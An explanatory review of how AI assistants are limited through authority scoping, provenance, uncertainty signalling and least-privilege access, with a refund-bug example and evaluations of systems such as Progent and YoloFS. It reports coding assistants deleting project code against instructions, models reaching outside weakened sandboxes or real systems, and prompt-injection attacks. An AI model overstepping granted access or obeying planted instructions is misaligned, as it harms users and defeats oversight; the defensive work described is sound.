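# Authority limits, source tracing, uncertainty signals and least-privilege access in AI assistants

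## What the four requirements are and where they come from

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools, files or data that works on a user's behalf, including systems that their makers call agents. People who use these assistants at work ask four things of them. The assistant should stay within a declared boundary and stop when a decision needs human judgment (authority scoping). It should record where each output or action came from (provenance). It should signal when evidence is missing or its confidence is low. And it should have only the access that the current task needs, a rule long known as least privilege. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, April 2026) brought the four together from a survey of software developers at Microsoft, though security engineers and automation researchers had worked on most of them for decades.

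Much of the evidence comes from software development, because developers adopted these tools quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 Stack Overflow survey found 31% of developers using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 found 59%.

### How an assistant acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it context, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. The harness sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools and any relevant files or instructions. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a file to open or a command to run. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs or refuses it, adds the outcome to the model's context, and the cycle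 repeats. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent this way, as a language model plus a generic coding harness, and gives Claude Code and OpenAI Codex as examples.

Some of what an assistant does in the loop never shows in the finished work. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret while the resulting code looks clean. Controlling an assistant therefore requires controlling its actions along the way as well as its output.

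Four terms for that control are easy to confuse. *Authority* is all the resources an assistant may reach and all the effects it may cause. A *permission* is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading a repository (a project's store of code and its history). A *grant* is a decision to give an assistant part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive action or of a wider grant.

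Suppose a bookkeeper who can see the payroll and pay suppliers wants an AI assistant's help with the month's invoices. The bookkeeper gives the assistant only two permissions, to read the order records and to write draft invoices, and both expire on Friday. Each invoice needs the bookkeeper's approval before it is sent to a customer. If the drafting tool can also overwrite any file in the accounts folder, the assistant has more authority than the bookkeeper meant to give it, regardless of the permissions listed.

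### Older roots

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for keeping users of shared computers from reading or changing information they have no right to. Two of them apply to AI assistants. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine. Complete mediation holds that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it should treat remembered approvals with suspicion, since the authority behind them may have changed. In an AI assistant, the harness is the natural place for this check because the model's tool calls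 already pass through it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a limit on access can bring a person into the decision. In one of their examples, an airline might stop its reservation agents from printing passenger lists, so that a request from the police reaches the right level of management. Their glossary calls this general kind of rule a "prescript". A person must follow it before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Today's approval prompts serve a similar purpose.

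The smallest set of privileges for a job is easiest to specify when someone knows the steps in advance, as with a payroll program that does much the same thing every month. An AI assistant receives a goal and chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody may know at the start which permissions it will need.

Researchers on automation asked how much of a task to hand to a machine and where a person should step in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris divided the possibilities into five levels, which *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted to software work. At the first level, AI has no part. At the second, it makes suggestions while the developer decides and does the work. At the third, AI may do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off. At the fourth, AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes, and at the fifth, it runs with minimal human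 involvement. The two transitions that matter most in the paper's analysis are the action boundary, where AI goes from advising to producing the work, and the decision-making boundary, where the developer's sign-off becomes optional.

At the higher levels, people risk growing complacent and losing track of what the machine is doing. Frequent stops are not a simple solution. A question interrupts the person, but a wrong guess creates work to repair later. Repeated warnings also get less attention over time, as Wu and colleagues note in their review of that research.

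People delegate to colleagues every day without drawing up a list of requirements, and *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains why software is different. A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it and can answer questions about it, but an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for that. Agents also produce work too quickly for meetings and audits that suit the pace of human output. An outsider has to deceive a colleague to steer them, while planting an instruction in a document may be enough to steer an agent. People also say "I don't know", or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read, whereas current models write in much the same fluent register whether or not the basis is sound. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Dykstra grants that human delegation has its own old failures, including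 insider threats. Still, it explains the list well, because much of what developers ask of assistants is what they could more or less take for granted in a coworker.

### The Microsoft survey

*To Copilot and Beyond* draws on a survey emailed to 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025, to which 1,193 responded. The researchers removed responses that were incomplete or patterned, failed an attention check, or came from people with no experience of AI tools, which left 860. Each respondent picked two or three areas of work, such as development or infrastructure, and answered two open questions about each: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role, and what they did not want it to handle and why.

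Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, independently proposed themes for sorting the answers, and GPT-5.2 merged the proposals into one list, called a codebook. Two researchers compared every theme with the answers cited for it and split, merged, added or removed themes before the sorting began. All three models then coded every answer against the approved list. A theme counted for an answer when at least two models assigned it.

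This produced a list of 22 systems that developers wanted and did not have, each with conditions attached. In the development area, the most popular request was for help with technical debt, the backlog of tedious maintenance that builds up in old code. It came from 50.1% of the 353 people who gave substantive answers there. They wanted changes in pieces small enough to review, and they wanted the system to stay within its authorised boundary even if it found neighbouring code worth cleaning up. One developer described the alternative: "next thing I know there are new classes and new files". Developers wanted a system that recovers the reasons behind old design decisions to show the source of every answer. They wanted one that investigates live faults to state its uncertainty explicitly and never hide it behind confident language. For infrastructure work, they wanted AI to have read-only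 access. One respondent wrote that an AI "does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert".

Choudhuri and colleagues treat the four recurring conditions as design requirements. They leave open how strict these requirements should be, since developers may bypass a tool that constrains them too much.

The percentages measure demand for particular systems. For the four conditions, the claim is only that they recurred "often enough" to treat as guardrails, so the survey can't be used to rank them or estimate how many developers would insist on each. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same survey, comes closer to a count. Respondents had to choose five of eight principles for AI tools in each area of their work, which kept them from calling everything important. Reliability and safety came first with 85%, then privacy and security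 with 77% and transparency with 72%. Accountability, which in that list included provenance, and the user's ability to steer the tool each got 67%. These principles are related to the four requirements but not the same, and six of the eight came from Microsoft's own framework for responsible AI.

### Bounded delegation

Choudhuri and colleagues call the pattern behind the conditions "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take over the assembly work around their craft, but not the craft itself. A design tool should generate alternatives without choosing among them, and a compliance tool should find gaps without signing anything off.

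The researchers think part of this boundary may move as models improve, because some of the caution reflects unreliable tools. The rest probably will not move, they argue, because it reflects what developers feel accountable for and see as part of their professional identity. Respondents kept certain decisions for themselves even when they granted that AI could plausibly make them. One wrote that final design decisions are "the part that people should be accountable for". The researchers explain this with work-design theory, which counts ownership of a coherent piece of work among the things that make a job meaningful.

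That is a prediction, and a single survey from July 2025 is weak support for it. The respondents all worked for one company, and the preferences they stated may differ from what they would do with a better tool. They were also describing the tools of mid-2025, before the models of that November made coding agents considerably more reliable. Some of the groups are tiny: the 11.9% who asked for help with sorting customer tickets come to about a dozen people out of 101. The three models used as coders agreed very closely, averaging 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but they could all make the same mistake. The safeguards against this are the researchers' review of the codebook and their spot checks.

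The other two papers on the survey add detail but no independent confirmation, since the respondents are the same people. *You Shall Not Pass!* uses the five-level scale to classify the responses of the 448 developers who gave substantive written answers. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf, and those who identified with a task were less likely to let it make decisions. Both results fit the theory. *AI Where It Matters* reports that accountability went with more openness to AI help and more use of it, which also fits. People who are accountable for a task seem to welcome help but want to keep the final decision. However, developers with more AI experience were also more accepting of autonomy, so the boundary may shift as people get used to the tools.

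A later survey of different people provides a better test. In August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked 242 developers, 171 of them regular users of coding agents, who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Among the users, 86% said the final judgment that a change is ready to ship should rest mainly or entirely with the human, and 83% said the same of deciding what a task must achieve. Users and non-users agreed overwhelmingly that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The division of labour seemed less fixed. Ververs and colleagues compared the answers with the 2025 writings of four well-known early adopters, who had kept to themselves the jobs of judging which information matters for a task and splitting work into reviewable pieces. The 2026 users treated both jobs as shared with the agent. 66% of them also left implementing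 a change and checking it with automated tests mainly or entirely to the agent, although a year earlier one Microsoft respondent had called writing code the core of the job and the part they enjoyed.

The comparison is rough because four bloggers are a weak baseline, the 2026 respondents came through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Even so, the claim about accountability holds up better than the claim about craft. Developers still decide whether to ship, but their idea of craft seems easier to change, and many no longer consider writing the code part of it.

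A third possibility is that the boundary moves when the limits improve rather than when the models do. Wu and colleagues asked 203 current users of coding agents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy. Some asked for reliability, but in more than half of the responses, users asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The autonomy people already granted varied much more between developers than between activities, so there may be no single boundary for the whole profession.

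Dykstra also uses the phrase "bounded delegation", but for a security property: explicit bounds on what a system may decide, modify, invoke or deploy, which accountable people set in advance and the agent cannot rewrite while it runs. The developers at Microsoft described limits they wanted respected. Much of the engineering behind the four requirements goes into making such limits hold whether or not the model follows them, as Dykstra's definition requires.

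### Workers outside Microsoft

Other people at work broadly ask for the same things, though the studies are small. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), a study done at the business-software company SAP, covers office work in general. Human control came out as the most important of its eight principles, and 95% of participants said a person must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision, such as choosing a supplier or spending above a set limit. 85% said an agent must enforce access according to the user's role, and 75% wanted to be able to verify its actions and output easily. The criteria also include clear signs of uncertainty and of the limits of an agent's knowledge, so all four requirements appear under other names. But the participants were a small, self-selected group at a workshop, and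 they were ranking a list that the researchers had drawn partly from earlier literature, so they endorsed these ideas without coming up with all of them unprompted.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields that included telecommunications, defence, banking and aviation. The organisations differed on eight dimensions, including the scope of an agent's authority and the traceability of its work. Interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else, but they disagreed on how to establish this. Bosch and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to fit the amount of authority the organisation gives the AI, and that stricter or more advanced safeguards are not better in themselves.

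Most of this evidence is about what people say they want. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam et al., 2026) instead observed fifteen researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, as they thought aloud while using AI tools to explore scientific literature. The output's confident tone made it harder for them to tell which parts needed the closest checking, and they struggled to establish where the material came from because they could not see how the tools had found and assembled it. These difficulties show the need for provenance and signs of uncertainty during actual work, in a field with no code to review.

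### A running example

A single case can involve all four requirements. A customer of an online shop returns one of three items from an order placed with a discount voucher, then writes to complain that the refund is too small. A developer passes the ticket to a coding assistant and asks it to fix the fault in the repository that contains the refund code.

The job combines two of the systems on the Microsoft developers' list, one that investigates faults and one that sorts customer tickets. Four things make the job harder than it looks.

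The developer can open every repository in the company, but this task concerns only the refund repository. If the assistant finds the same faulty arithmetic in the gift card code, it might try to help by fixing that too. Under authority scoping, it should leave that code unchanged and mention the error. Least privilege goes further and withholds write access to everything outside the refund repository, so the limit does not depend on the model following it.

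The code and its documentation also lack a business rule for dividing a voucher's value when a customer returns only part of an order. The assistant could spread the discount over all three items or take it off the most expensive one, and either version would run and pass tests written to match. But this decision concerns the company's money and its promises to customers, so authority scoping calls for escalation, which means stopping work to hand a question or decision to a person. Here, that person is whoever is responsible for refunds.

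The assistant cannot read the payment logs, which would show how much the shop sent back. It can infer a likely cause from the code but cannot confirm it. Uncertainty signalling requires the assistant to present that cause as a hypothesis and to name the missing logs. Any confidence it states should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such statements turn out to be right. If the evidence is too thin even for a hypothesis, the assistant should decline to answer, which is called abstention. The restriction on the logs is an example of least privilege, and only someone entitled to widen the assistant's access can lift it.

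Finally, the ticket contains the customer's name, home address, email address and part of a card number. The repair needs only the prices, the voucher and the refund. Least privilege applies to data as much as to tools, so the personal details should stay out of the model's context. The developers who wanted a ticket-sorting system similarly asked for sensitive fields to be masked before the system looks anything up.

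When the assistant has a patch ready, the developer has to decide whether to accept it. Provenance is a record that connects the changed lines to the complaint, the tests that ran, and the person who settled the voucher rule. It makes it possible for the developer to decide in reasonable time. If the patch cites a policy document, the citation should be faithful, meaning that it points to the source the model actually used and not to one that merely agrees.

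## Declaring an assistant's limits and enforcing them

The developer with the refund ticket might type, "Fix the fault in this ticket. Change only the refund code, and ask the refunds manager before you decide how to split a voucher." A capable model will usually comply. But the instruction is only text in the model's context, like the ticket and every file the assistant opens, and the harness doesn't block tool calls that violate it. To enforce the limit whatever the model does, someone has to write it as a rule that ordinary software can check each call against.

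### What a rule can bound

The crudest kind of rule allows or forbids an entire tool, such as file editing. Web permissions often work this way. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you let an app use your account, grants permission for a type of operation, usually without specifying the details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the assistant may make transfers, and a yes covers any amount to any recipient.

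A better rule also bounds the tool's arguments, which are the inputs that the model fills in, such as an amount, a recipient or the location of a file. It can expire at a set time, cap the total spending and reserve some decisions for a person. A rule for the refund job might look like this:

```
Task:   repair the refund calculation reported in the ticket
Ends:   when the developer closes the task, or Friday at 18:00

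ALLOW   read_file      if the file is in refunds/ or giftcards/
ALLOW   edit_file      if the file is in refunds/
ALLOW   run_tests      if the test suite is "refunds"
ALLOW   send_message   if the recipient is the developer
                       or the refunds manager
ASK     the refunds manager before edit_file
                       if the file is refunds/voucher_split
LIMIT   model and computing costs to $20 for the whole task
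REFUSE  everything else, and return the reason
```

The assistant may read the gift card code, so it can notice and report the same faulty arithmetic there, but it can't change that code. The payment logs do not appear in the rule, so the last line puts them off limits.

The line that begins with ASK is the weakest because the developer cares about a decision, but the harness can only detect an edit to a file. If the assistant works out the voucher split somewhere else in the refund folder, the call matches an ALLOW line and goes through. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a similar loss at a later stage. A user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service validates that credential correctly but would still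 deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob. For the translation to be sound, Zhou and Zhang require the approved policy to permit every effect that the final controls allow. The controls may be stricter than the policy, though this blocks some useful work.

Enforcing a spending cap also requires a record of earlier purchases. Suppose an assistant may buy one item and hands the job to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. Retrying a purchase after a timeout can also buy the item twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each purchase reserves its part of the limit before it goes ahead. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and counted limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

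### Where the rules come from

An assistant's task can change from one request to the next, so the rule limiting what it may do has to change too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The right rule allows the assistant only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant needs a different rule.

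Rules written by hand do not depend on a model's interpretation, and someone who knows the work can make them exact. But one fixed rule usually has to serve many tasks. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tried two fixed rules on an assistant with 20 file and email tasks. A rule against all changes prevented inappropriate actions, but it also kept the assistant from completing any of the tasks. A rule that allowed everything except deletion let the assistant finish 12.2 tasks on average, but did not stop it from forwarding emails it should have left alone.

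Coding assistants come with fixed defaults of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six assistants. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their built-in tools write anywhere in the user's project, while Gemini's command-line assistant blocks its built-in tools from accessing anything outside the project. For the refund job, write access to the whole project would be too broad if the project held all the shop's code, and a ban on outside files would be too strict if a test needed a shared configuration file.

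**Rules derived from the task** avoid this because they are written anew for each request. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes the rule from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and folder names. This model never reads the emails or files themselves, because an outsider could have planted instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. Ordinary code then enforces the rule.

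In one example, a user named Alice asks the assistant to reply to urgent work emails. Conseca's rule allows it to send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject. The rule also forbids deleting anything. Each line has a short explanation that a person can check, and checking them here reveals two problems. The rule is too broad because it accepts any address at the company, while the explanation restricts recipients to people on the email list. The subject line condition is too narrow because it would block a reply to an urgent message whose subject didn't contain the word.

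Better wording would not help when the necessary actions are specified in text that the rule-writing model is not allowed to read. This happens when the user asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's email requests, and in the refund job, where the customer wrote the ticket. CapScope, a coding harness described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), is designed to work within this limitation. It predicts what the task will need and sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. The limit therefore can't be raised by an instruction hidden in the code or by a legitimate discovery that the fix needs another folder.

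PAuth, a system built by Sharma and colleagues, goes further and derives the exact calls from the user's request. Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the recipient, the amount (the balance divided by four) and the condition (a balance above $1,000). When the assistant asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature. Chase checks the signature, calculates that the payment should be $300, and accepts a transfer of that amount to Citi. If the assistant tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

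That precision depends on the request determining the steps, and Sharma and colleagues assume the request is unambiguous. When a value comes from a file or from the model's judgment, the server cannot predict it and has to ask the user. "Fix the refund fault" determines almost nothing in advance because the model has yet to write the code, so PAuth would have to ask about nearly every edit. It suits payments and bookings much better than programming. PAuth could also allow too much if the server's model interpreted an ambiguous request more broadly than the user intended.

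**Rules tied to a plan** are set after the assistant has proposed its steps. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object both to rules that only a security expert can write and to systems that rely on a language model to confine the assistant. MiniScope instead orders permissions by which ones contain which others, assigns weights, and solves for the lowest-weight set that covers the proposed plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that this design leaves open whether there is only one best answer. There may be more than one, because access to one customer's records for a year and access to every customer's records for a day might both suffice for a task, and neither contains the other. The choice then depends on the weights that somebody assigned.

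A minimal set of permissions for a bad plan can still be far too broad. The refund assistant could reproduce the fault with test data in the repository, or it could search the live payment logs. The second plan needs the logs, so an exact calculation of its permissions would include them. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege starts with the choice of plan. Among plans that would do the job well enough, the assistant should first look for one whose required permissions, A(π) for a plan π, fit within the permissions G that it already has (A(π) ⊆ G). It should ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

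Plans also go out of date, which makes their rules too narrow. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the assistant only the tool that its current step requires. It also warns that a fixed plan becomes a liability when it is flawed and the system cannot revise it. Debugging requires many such revisions, because the purpose of the first few steps is to find out what the later ones should be.

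### Why the check belongs outside the model

Security engineers resist giving a model a rule and relying on it to comply, although this would be simpler. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model refuses a forbidden action with some probability, which depends on the wording and everything else in its context. Even if it refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove that it will always refuse. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists relying on an assistant's own judgment about a tool call without an independent check as a mistake.

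The alternative applies complete mediation, the 1975 principle that a system should check every access. Surapani and colleagues place that check at the tool call, when the model's text is about to have an effect. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks that developers use to build assistants and found that they let a developer choose which tools an assistant has but do not, by default, authorise each call. With such a framework, a refund assistant that has a file editor can use it on any file the editor can reach.

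The model must also be unable to rewrite the rule. In the experimental design of *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people specify the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot add to them. The service that holds the data checks each request against that list before acting on it. Because the check happens at the service, it also applies to requests that arrive by a route the harness does not control.

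### One tool call through the harness

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind in the harness. Suppose the model in the refund assistant also tries to repair the gift card code and returns a call to edit_file with a location in the gift card folder.

The harness collects the rules for edit_file, puts prohibitions ahead of permissions, and fills in the actual location in each condition. No rule matches, including the permission for the refund folder, so the call fails by default and the file stays unchanged. This decision doesn't involve a language model, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

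Progent can then end the run, ask the user, or return an error to the model. By default it returns an error, with the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This lets useful work continue and is harmless for the gift card edit. It would be a poor choice for the voucher decision, because the developer wants the assistant to stop there rather than look for a workaround.

Tasks also change as the assistant learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the jobs in an email. The assistant opens the email and only then learns that it has to post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. At such points, Progent has a language model propose new rules, and ordinary software determines whether they need approval. If the proposed rules allow no tool call that the current rules forbid, they take effect automatically. Otherwise they count as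 an expansion and require approval. The software compares the two sets of rules using a solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true.

A planted instruction may lead the model that proposes the rules to request extra permissions, but any such request will still be flagged as an expansion, which a person must approve. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

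The guarantee covers the enforcement of the rules, not their quality. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its protection depends on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write them. Shi and colleagues also accept that an assistant can end up with more access than it needs if a request is vague or the user approves a bad expansion of that access.

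### Below the harness

A check in the harness works with the name and arguments of a tool call. These describe the call's effect fairly well for a file editor but may reveal very little about it for a tool that runs programs.

The refund rule, for instance, allows the assistant to run the tests. But the tests are code, and the assistant may edit them. If their set-up step empties a database that another team also uses, the harness records only an allowed call to run the refund tests. An approval prompt would not help much, because the developer would be approving the name of a script. The request can look routine, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found cases of this in 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding assistants misusing access to files.

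Some harnesses try to close the gap by comparing the text of each command with a list of patterns. Copilot in the VS Code editor has 122 such rules by default, which take up 5,600 lines of code. This method is weak because many different commands can delete a file, and one command can do many things depending on its inputs. Zhong and colleagues linked 52 of the reports to this weakness. In another 77 reports, a limit applied only to the built-in file tools, so a general command could do what those tools were barred from doing.

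An operating system sandbox is a firmer boundary because it restricts the files and connections that a running program can reach, whichever command started it. If the refund tests tried to write to the gift card folder, the write would fail. However, the sandbox has no information about the purpose of the work, so it would still allow a command to delete the whole refund folder, where changes are permitted. Some of the reports also describe sandboxes that blocked test suites or project builds, after which the harness offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. People who saw this offer often enough turned the sandbox off.

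Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which applies this kind of confinement to the separate programs that supply an assistant with tools. In a browser, an assistant works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where it may click would mean little. ceLLMate, which Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. A purchase has to produce such a request whichever buttons the assistant clicks. The method depends on the website's developers to specify what each request does.

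Zhong and colleagues moved the check into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their YoloFS holds every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it. After each command, the assistant receives a list of the files that changed and can restore an earlier state. Because reading a secret cannot be undone, YoloFS asks before it allows access to sensitive files. Being able to undo changes reduces the need for a perfect rule at the start, and some of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted this ability before they would grant more autonomy. YoloFS protects only files, so it cannot recall a message or restore a record that the assistant deleted from a remote database.

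### What the tests measured

In most tests of these systems, researchers plant malicious instructions in material the assistant reads and count how often it carries them out. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests of SEAgent. SEAgent labels each assistant, tool and data source, and blocks both forbidden calls and forbidden sequences of calls.

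| System | Harmful actions | Ordinary work | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, on the AgentDojo tests | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task success stayed about the same | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, on the ASB tests | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Task success stayed about the same | Shi and colleagues |
| PAuth | All 634 altered calls led to a question for the user | All 100 legitimate tasks passed without an extra question | Sharma and colleagues |
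| Conseca | Refused to forward emails when the task did not call for it | 12.0 of 20 tasks finished, against 14.0 with no limits | Tsai and Bagdasarian |
| SEAgent | No attack succeeded | Task success matched an unprotected assistant | Ji and colleagues |
| YoloFS | The assistant undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks; YoloFS held the rest for the user | 99% of 112 routine tasks succeeded, as they did without it | Zhong and colleagues |

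The Progent results are more impressive than they first appear, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every expansion. The initial rule provided most of the protection, cutting successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, although the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Many of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Manually written rules stopped those attacks as well.

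Conseca's figures come from a small trial with synthetic tasks. Its rules blocked some steps that a task did not strictly require, and the basic assistant then failed to find another way. Still, the assistant using Conseca finished about as many tasks as the one with the permissive fixed rule. Whether Conseca allowed forwarding also depended on the context. It let the assistant forward messages as instructed in an urgent email when the user wanted the tasks in such emails carried out, but not when the user only wanted the inbox sorted.

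There is less evidence about delay. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that writing a rule with a language model can take seconds per task. Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected system in tests with several assistants, and Zhong and colleagues measured a negligible slowdown in file operations. A few seconds at the start hardly matter for an hour-long coding job. These figures don't include the time spent waiting for a person to approve an expansion, which could take much longer.

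More importantly, attacks are only part of the problem. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that assistants exceed their limits only when hostile input prompts them to. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 21 involved planted instructions, while in 130 the model chose a wrong action. These are not rates for ordinary use, because people post only the accidents they notice and find worth reporting. But the counts suggest that a system could score perfectly on attack tests and still fail to prevent many everyday accidents.

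A rule can stop a mistaken call as readily as a malicious one, but only if the call is out of bounds, and often it isn't. In 58% of the reports that described actual or demonstrated harm, the damage stayed inside the project. The refund rule's limit on folders would not prevent that kind of accident.

### When the model's restraint is the only limit

In 56 cases from the same reports, the model did not follow a user's explicit instruction. One user told an assistant to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Another turned off delete protection so that an assistant could remove duplicates, and the assistant later deleted 90% of the project. In 28 of the cases, the harness dropped the instruction from the model's context when it condensed a long session. A more obedient model would not have helped in those cases, because the instruction was no longer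 in its context.

Assistants also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of eleven assistants in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the assistants chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

A model's restraint can improve quickly. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported results from tests in which Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Even the lower rate would be too high for a company that relied on restraint alone. If it held in ordinary work, which the test cannot establish, a thousand tasks a day would produce about thirty breaches.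 The newer model also said more often that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

External boundaries can also fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also attributed the incidents to the models' behavior, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A correct boundary would have contained the models, but more caution might have led them to stop even after it failed.

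That is a good reason to train models for restraint as well as confine them, and Progent's results suggest that the benefits add up. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model with strong safety training, and 0.5% of the time when Progent was added. For a version of Meta's Llama trained specifically against planted instructions, Progent cut the rate from 4.8% to 0.3%. Better restraint should also reduce blocked calls and interruptions.

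Training matters most in cases that rules cannot catch. Shi and colleagues exclude two such cases from Progent's protection: attacks that only change what the assistant writes to the user, and attacks that steer it towards one legitimate option over another. A more ordinary case arises in the refund job, where the assistant may edit any file in the refund folder. It could settle the voucher question in a file that the ASK line does not mention, and every call would pass the check. The rule cannot make the assistant recognise that the decision belongs to the refunds manager.

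## Giving an assistant only the access a task needs

The refund rule blocks edits outside the refund folder, but the harness that enforces it may still hold a credential for everything the developer can open. This credential is usually a token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. If the rule has a gap, the credential determines how much a mistake can affect.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example from GitHub, where developers store code and discuss it in threads called issues. A developer connects a coding assistant using a classic personal access token with the broad "repo" scope (a named bundle of permissions). The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. The developer asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which needs only two read-only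 tools. An attacker can exploit the access that the task doesn't need. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an assistant to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

Excess access was common before AI assistants. The same paper cites an analysis of several cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found too much access in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Most excess access does no harm because its holders never use it, but an assistant might use it if it follows instructions in something it reads.

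### Whose credentials the assistant uses

The simplest way to give an assistant access is to lend it the user's own login or token, but the services it connects to then cannot distinguish the assistant from the user. Their logs record the assistant's actions as the user's, and a mistake can reach everything the user can. Cutting off the assistant may also mean cancelling a credential the user needs for other work.

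The alternative is to give the assistant its own identity, much like a separate staff account. The assistant's actions then appear in the logs under its own name, and the company can give it fewer permissions than the user has or shut it off independently. Enterprise Security Tech describes guidance that recommends this approach, with tightly limited privileges for each agent. It also warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit logs. A separate name in the log is therefore of limited use unless the company can also establish who asked for the action and what they allowed.

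Giving an assistant a separate identity creates a new problem when it has permissions that its user lacks. An intern who isn't allowed to open the payroll could ask the assistant to open it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues argue that to prevent it, a system has to check whose authority the assistant is exercising and for what task, as well as whether its credential is valid.

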